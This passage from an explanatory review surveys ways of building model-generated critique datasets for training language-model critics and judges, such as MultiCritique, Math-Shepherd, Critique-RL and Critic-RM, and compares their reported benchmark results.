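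If the scarcity view is right, paid critique would help most in fields such as medicine and law, but experts in those fields are expensive and hard to recruit. *FindTheFlaws*, the broadest of these collections, has 648 programming problems but only 10 legal questions, and it took six lawyers to review those 10.

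## Critique datasets generated by models

Human critiques are expensive, so developers also have models or programs produce them. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cost of $0.29 per critique, compared with the $8 that Shepherd's vendor quoted. At $0.29 each, 10 million critiques would cost about $3 million instead of $80 million.

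A developer can ask strong models for critiques, insert errors into correct answers, label each step of a solution by trying to finish the solution from that step, or reward a critic model when its critiques prove right or useful. None of these methods needs a human critic, though some need an answer key.

### Combining critiques from several models

The simplest approach is to have one strong model, usually GPT-4, criticize thousands of answers. But GPT-4 sometimes misdescribes a flaw or suggests a bad fix, and a model that learns from its critiques may pick up the same faults. Lan and colleagues tried to filter out such mistakes by comparing several models' critiques. They built their dataset, MultiCritique, in five steps:

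1. They collected about 10,700 queries covering 123 types of task and had eleven models answer them. For most tasks they chose a weak, a middling and a strong answer to each query, which gave about 32,100 answers in all.
2. GPT-4 described each task, listed criteria for a good answer and, except in mathematics and code, wrote a reference answer.
3. Four models, including GPT-4, criticized each answer separately. For every flaw, they gave its location, a description, a suggested fix, its type and its severity.
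4. GPT-4 read all four critiques together and sorted each criticism into one of seven quality categories.
5. GPT-4 merged the sound criticisms into a single critique, corrected or dropped the others, and added an overall score.

In the pencil example, three models might identify the missing 20 in step 2 while the fourth marks the subtraction in step 3 as wrong. GPT-4 should keep the first criticism and drop the second. Lan and colleagues didn't let the models discuss their critiques because, in early tests, the models influenced each other too easily.

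They also built 19,700 pairs of better and worse critiques for reinforcement learning. To check each pair, they had four small models revise the answer eight times with each critique. They kept the pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average.

The table shows how well a small model, InternLM2-7B, judged answers on the CriticBench of Lin, Gou and colleagues after training on different datasets. GPT-4 wrote the critiques in the three rival datasets.

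| Model and critique data | F1 on CriticBench |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B, no critique data | 24.71 |
| InternLM2-7B, Feedback-Collection | 49.76 |
| InternLM2-7B, UltraFeedback | 58.67 |
| InternLM2-7B, Auto-J | 67.76 |
| InternLM2-7B, MultiCritique | 75.15 |
| InternLM2-7B, MultiCritique plus reinforcement learning | 75.66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no critique data | 70.71 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no critique data | 78.75 |

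About half of the gain from 24.71 to 75.15 only brought the model up to the level of random guessing, which scores 50.80. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model of similar size, reached 70.71 without any of this data.

Using four models instead of one also helped only a little. On a second benchmark, GPT-4 graded critiques from a model trained on the merged data at 5.17 out of 10, compared with 5.07 after training on GPT-4's critiques alone. The check on revisions mattered more. Reinforcement learning lowered the critique score from 5.71 to 4.84 without the check, but raised it to 6.07 with the check. In the iGSM experiments, too, many inaccurate marks could be worse than none.

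### Inserting errors with a program

A program can change 168 to 148 in a correct solution to the pencil problem and record that step 2 is wrong. McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert bugs into code to train CriticGPT, but a program can insert thousands of errors at almost no cost.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, used this method to train critics that catch mistakes in reading tables, such as taking a number from the wrong column. They started with responses by Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer, then applied one of four rules:

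- Swap a value that the response uses with another value from the same column.
- Swap it with another value from the same row.
- Delete the row that contains it.
- If the response lists every row, remove one row from the list.

The first three rules change the table but not the response. Suppose a response correctly reports that Sweden won the most silver medals, with 4. If the program swaps Sweden's gold and silver counts in the table, the response no longer matches it. Qwen3-8B then answered the question three more times, and Yang and colleagues kept the example only if the final answer changed.

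This last check removes harmless changes, but it may also make the inserted errors less like real ones. When Qwen3-8B misread a table in WTQ, the table-question dataset that supplied the training data, its final answer was still right 46.89% of the time. A critic trained on the inserted errors would get few examples of mistakes that leave the final answer right.

### Labeling steps by trying to finish the solution

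A program that inserts an error knows where it is, but the error is artificial. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, instead labeled the steps of solutions that models had written unprompted. (The dataset has no connection to Meta's Shepherd.) Their method stops a solution after a given step and has a model, called the completer, finish it several times. If c of N continuations reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

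soft label = c / N

hard label = "good" if c ≥ 1, and "bad" if c = 0.

The table applies this method to the pencil problem with eight continuations and invented results.

| Solution so far | Continuations that reach 118 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: The school buys 7 × 24 pencils | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Good |
| Step 2 added: 7 × 24 = 148 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Bad |
| Step 2 added, with one lucky recovery | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Good |

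After step 1, the completer usually multiplies correctly and reaches 118. After step 2, it normally subtracts 50 from 148 and gets 98, so the fall from seven successes to none shows where the error is. But in the last row, one continuation by chance redoes the multiplication, gets 168 and ends in 118. The hard label therefore marks the incorrect multiplication as good. The soft label is still low, so it preserves most of the evidence against the step.

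If each continuation has a probability p of recovering from a wrong step, the probability that the hard label is mistaken is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 5%, this is about 19% for four continuations and 34% for eight. Using fewer continuations, however, makes a sound step more likely to look bad. On a hard problem where the completer succeeds from a sound step only 20% of the time, four continuations will all fail 41% of the time, and eight will all fail 17% of the time.

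Wang, Li and colleagues checked the method against human labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. When a 70-billion-parameter completer wrote four continuations for each step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attribute to wrong steps being labeled good. They still used eight continuations and hard labels for the full dataset, partly because hard labels were easier to train on. In their tests, judges trained on soft labels did about as well as those trained on hard labels.

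Lucky recoveries are probably more common with current models. A reasoning model that rechecks its work may reach the correct answer, 118, from almost any starting point, so nearly every step would be labeled good. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers gave more accurate labels, but the completers of 2023 rechecked their work much less.

They labeled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a judge on them. The judge scored each step of a new solution, and the lowest step score was used as the solution's overall score. Llama-2-70B, fine-tuned on mathematics, wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and the table shows how often each method of choosing among them gave the right final answer.

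| Method of choosing | GSM8K (%) | 500 MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 88.0 | 39.4 |
| Judge trained on whole-solution labels | 91.8 | 40.4 |
| Judge trained on Math-Shepherd's step-level labels | 93.2 | 44.5 |

On MATH, the judge also did better than one trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human step-level labels. Wang, Li and colleagues give two likely reasons. Their dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K contains solutions by a GPT-4-based model, whose errors differ from those of the Llama models they tested. The result suggests that a large set of imperfect labels on the kind of errors the tested models make can be more useful than a smaller set of careful labels on other kinds, but it doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate than the human ones.

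### Rewarding verdicts and useful critiques

Reinforcement learning can train a critic without showing it an ideal critique for each answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of the same base model, an actor and a critic. The actor answers a question, and the critic judges the answer step by step and gives a verdict and advice. The actor then revises its answer, and the answer key shows whether each version is right.

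The method still needs some written critiques. Before reinforcement learning, the critic learns to imitate 6,000 model-written examples, though these don't come from a stronger teacher. Its training then has two stages:

- *Stage one* rewards verdicts. The critic gets 1 point if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.
- *Stage two* also rewards useful advice. The reward is R + 0.2 · V, where R is 1 if the revised answer is right and V is 1 if the verdict was right.

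A penalty in each stage keeps the critic from drifting too far from the model it started as.

On the pencil problem, a critic in stage two would get the full 1.2 points if it rejected the solution and the actor then revised its answer to 118. The critic would get 0.2 points if it rejected the solution but the actor's revised answer was also wrong.

Xi and colleagues added the first stage because rewarding only the revised answer worked badly. Critics trained that way became too cautious and encouraged the actor to keep its answers, right or wrong. Another version of the reward gave 1 point for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. Critics trained on it became too aggressive and led the actor to abandon right answers.

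The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards a critic only for its effect on the revised answer.

| Critic | MATH, final answers right (%) | MATH, verdicts right (%) | GSM8K, final answers right (%) | GSM8K, verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | – | 75.66 | – |
| Imitation of critiques only | 51.84 | 67.59 | 78.77 | 79.42 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 71.42 | 81.35 | 83.44 |
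| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 85.20 | 87.72 | 90.43 |

A critic that approved every original answer on GSM8K would be right 75.66% of the time. The critic trained only to imitate critiques did barely better, while Critique-RL did much better. So much of the gain came from training with an answer key rather than from imitating critiques.

The critic also raised final accuracy on two problem sets outside its training data. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA, whose questions require applying theorems. A critic can learn to judge solutions by training on problems with known answers, but the skill may not carry over well to harder material.

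### Learning to solve problems from critiques

Critiques can also replace answers as training text for models that won't be used as critics. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 question-answer pairs from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites. GPT-4o critiqued each answer and judged about 56% of them correct. The researchers then trained base models to write the critique when given the question and answer, and tested them on answering new questions.

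For comparison, Wang, Yue and Chen trained the same base models on 50,000 answers of three kinds. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original WebInstruct answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
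| Answers by GPT-4o | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The comparison between GPT-4o's critiques and its answers is especially useful because the same teacher wrote both. The post-thinking experiment by Tan and colleagues lacked such a control. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when trained on a set of shorter critiques, so the critique content itself seems to help a model learn to solve problems. Some of the benchmarks are small, and excluding one of them, Minerva-Math, shrinks the lead of critiques over GPT-4o's answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.7 points to 4.7.

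These scores measure how well the model solves problems, but the scarcity view is about how well it judges solutions. Wang, Yue and Chen also had the model criticize and revise its own answers, which worked worse than answering directly. The model overlooked real errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong. Training on 50,000 critiques had made it better at solving problems, but it still couldn't reliably judge its own work. This counts somewhat against the view that what models lack is practice at critique, although judging one's own answers may be unusually hard.

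Adding 50,000 worked solutions from another dataset lowered the average from 57.1% to 54.8%, still above the 49.7% from those solutions alone. A pretraining corpus contains far more finished answers than critiques, so the benefit of critiques might be smaller there.

### Selecting a model's own critiques

All the critiques in that experiment came from a stronger teacher model, which a developer of the most capable models doesn't have. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked without a stronger teacher to improve reward models, which give each answer a numerical score and which developers use to train other models.

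Yu and colleagues' method, Critic-RM, starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. In the public datasets they used, people had chosen the better answer. For mathematics, they paired a solution that reached the right answer with one that didn't. A model writes several critiques of each answer and scores the answer from 1 to 10 with each one. Yu and colleagues discard the pair unless the better answer has the higher average score. The same model then summarizes the remaining critiques or picks out the best ones. They train the reward model to write these critiques, and later to use them to predict a score.

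Accuracy was between 3.7% and 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and ordinary model judges. No stronger model took part, so the model could already write every critique in the data. The method added a way to pick out the better critiques, using human preferences and answer keys. This fits the view that models already have some ability to judge and need help using it. But the model had already gone through instruction training, so the ability may not have come from pretraining.

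### Mistakes that come from the teacher

When a teacher model writes the critiques, its mistakes enter the training data. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found that roughly 20% misjudged a correct step, missed an error or explained something imprecisely. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 10,000 of the 50,000 critiques are faulty, though a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error.

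Faulty critiques can still be useful for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0% on the six benchmarks when trained on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, about five points less than with GPT-4o's critiques but far above the base model's 37.8%. A model learning to solve problems may benefit from the correct mathematics in a critique even if the verdict is wrong. Wrong verdicts would do more harm to a model learning to judge solutions, because it has to learn the verdicts themselves.

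Merging several critiques, as Lan and colleagues did, removes some mistakes but probably not those the models share. GPT-4 also made the final decision on every criticism, so the merged critique could easily miss an error that GPT-4 failed to recognize.

Giving the judge model the correct answer helps more. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a response said the Soviet Union had won 7 silver medals, a number from the gold column. Their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accepted this when it saw only the table and the response, but found the mistake when it also had the correct answer to the question. With correct answers available, three human annotators agreed with its verdicts 92.67% of the time on average.

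### From inserted errors to real ones

Yang and colleagues also compared inserted errors with real ones as training data. They trained two critics from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one on real Qwen3-8B responses that Claude had labeled and the other on data with inserted errors. The test contained 3,600 passages by three models answering three sets of table questions, and half of the passages contained a real error.

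The untrained model had an F1 of 69.51 for spotting errors, barely above the 66.7 it would get by flagging every passage. The critic trained on real errors reached 78.16. When another model rewrote the passages this critic flagged, that model's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 54.77% to 61.66%.

The critic trained on inserted errors improved on responses from the same model, or to the same set of questions, as in its training data. It did worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on responses by Llama 4 Scout, a different type of model. Yang and colleagues suspect it had learned patterns specific to the inserted errors.

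The comparison somewhat favors the critic trained on real errors, because Claude labeled both its training data and the test. That critic may have learned some of Claude's labeling patterns as well as how to find errors. But this doesn't explain why a critic trained on inserted errors did worse than an untrained one.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with self-correction in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct the errors, but not to write them. The training didn't significantly improve performance, even on simple artificial tasks, and models often repeated a mistake right after catching it. Although the inserted errors covered the models' own mistakes well, the skill of correcting inserted errors transferred poorly to those mistakes.

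Ye and colleagues got large gains from retry data, which also contains inserted errors, but they used it throughout pretraining or in an equally long second stage. The difference in results may come from the amount of training, the tasks or the kind of error. The success of retry data in iGSM doesn't show that adding a few errors late in training would bring the same benefit.

Transfer is poor partly because many inserted errors are too easy to detect. In the iGSM experiments, the probe was much better at recognizing randomly picked errors than the model's own mistakes. A program could keep only errors that the current critic misses, much as the contractors did for CriticGPT. The remaining errors would be harder to detect, but they might not be more like real ones.

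Labels from continuations avoid this problem because a model made the mistakes unprompted. Critique-RL has the same advantage, but both methods need questions with a known final answer.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The first stage of Critique-RL rewards only the verdict. A critic that rejects the pencil solution because "step 1 should use addition" gets the same reward as one that finds the missing 20. With only two possible verdicts, a critic that reasons badly will often reach the right verdict by luck, and reinforcement learning then makes that bad reasoning more likely.

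The second stage should help, because bad advice usually leads to a bad revision, but it can't catch every case. If the critic falsely tells the actor that step 1 is wrong, the actor might redo the whole problem and get 118, and the critic would receive full marks.

The filter in Critic-RM has a similar gap. It checks whether the better answer gets the higher average score, so a critique that praises the better answer for the wrong reason can pass. Labels from continuations contain no reasons, so a judge trained on them can learn where a solution goes wrong without learning to explain why.

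Critiques often give wrong reasons even when their verdicts are right. In Counsel, about a third of the critiques that flagged a real error explained it badly. Xi and colleagues mainly report the accuracy of verdicts and of revised answers, and neither measure would show how often their critics reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues addressed the problem by rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, but this required expert annotations.

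### Whether generated critiques can replace natural ones

None of these studies directly compares natural and generated critiques. A fair test would start with several thousand answers that people have criticized in forums and have a model criticize the same answers. One copy of a base model would be trained on the human critiques and another on an equal amount of the generated ones. Both copies would then judge new answers containing natural errors that experts had marked.

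Auto-J, UltraFeedback, Feedback-Collection and MultiCritique together hold about 950 million tokens, by Lan and colleagues' count. That is close to the 1 billion tokens of critique roughly estimated earlier for a web corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The generated datasets presumably include a good deal of text besides the critiques, such as grading criteria and reference answers, but the comparison shows how quickly models can produce this material.

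Lan and colleagues found that the benefit of their data leveled off after about 12,000 examples. The teacher model may have been repeating the same kinds of criticism by then, and critiques from a wider range of people might add more.

Generated critiques also depend partly on natural ones. GPT-4 learned to criticize from text that people wrote and from whatever human feedback OpenAI used in its later training. Smaller models can learn that skill from its critiques, but the critiques are unlikely to cover faults that GPT-4 never learned to detect. Answer keys can supply new information, so methods that use them can improve a critic without a stronger teacher.

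The fields with the least public critique often have no answer keys. MultiCritique covers many types of task, but it lists 6,228 items for mathematical reasoning and only 90 for writing legal documents. In law or clinical medicine, there may be no final answer for a program to check, and the teacher model's judgment may be the weakest part of the process.

If these methods keep improving, the scarcity of critique on the web will matter less in practice, at least in mathematics and code, because developers will be able to generate the critiques they can't find. Scarcity could still explain how base models judge, since a base model finishes pretraining before any of this later training begins, and its judging reflects whatever critique its corpus contained.

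Success would not confirm the view either, because training on generated critiques might teach a model to judge, or it might only teach it to use an ability it already had. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the comparison of critiques and worked solutions during pretraining, with the same teacher model writing both. At $0.29 per critique, a hundred thousand critiques for a small version of that experiment would cost about $29,000.
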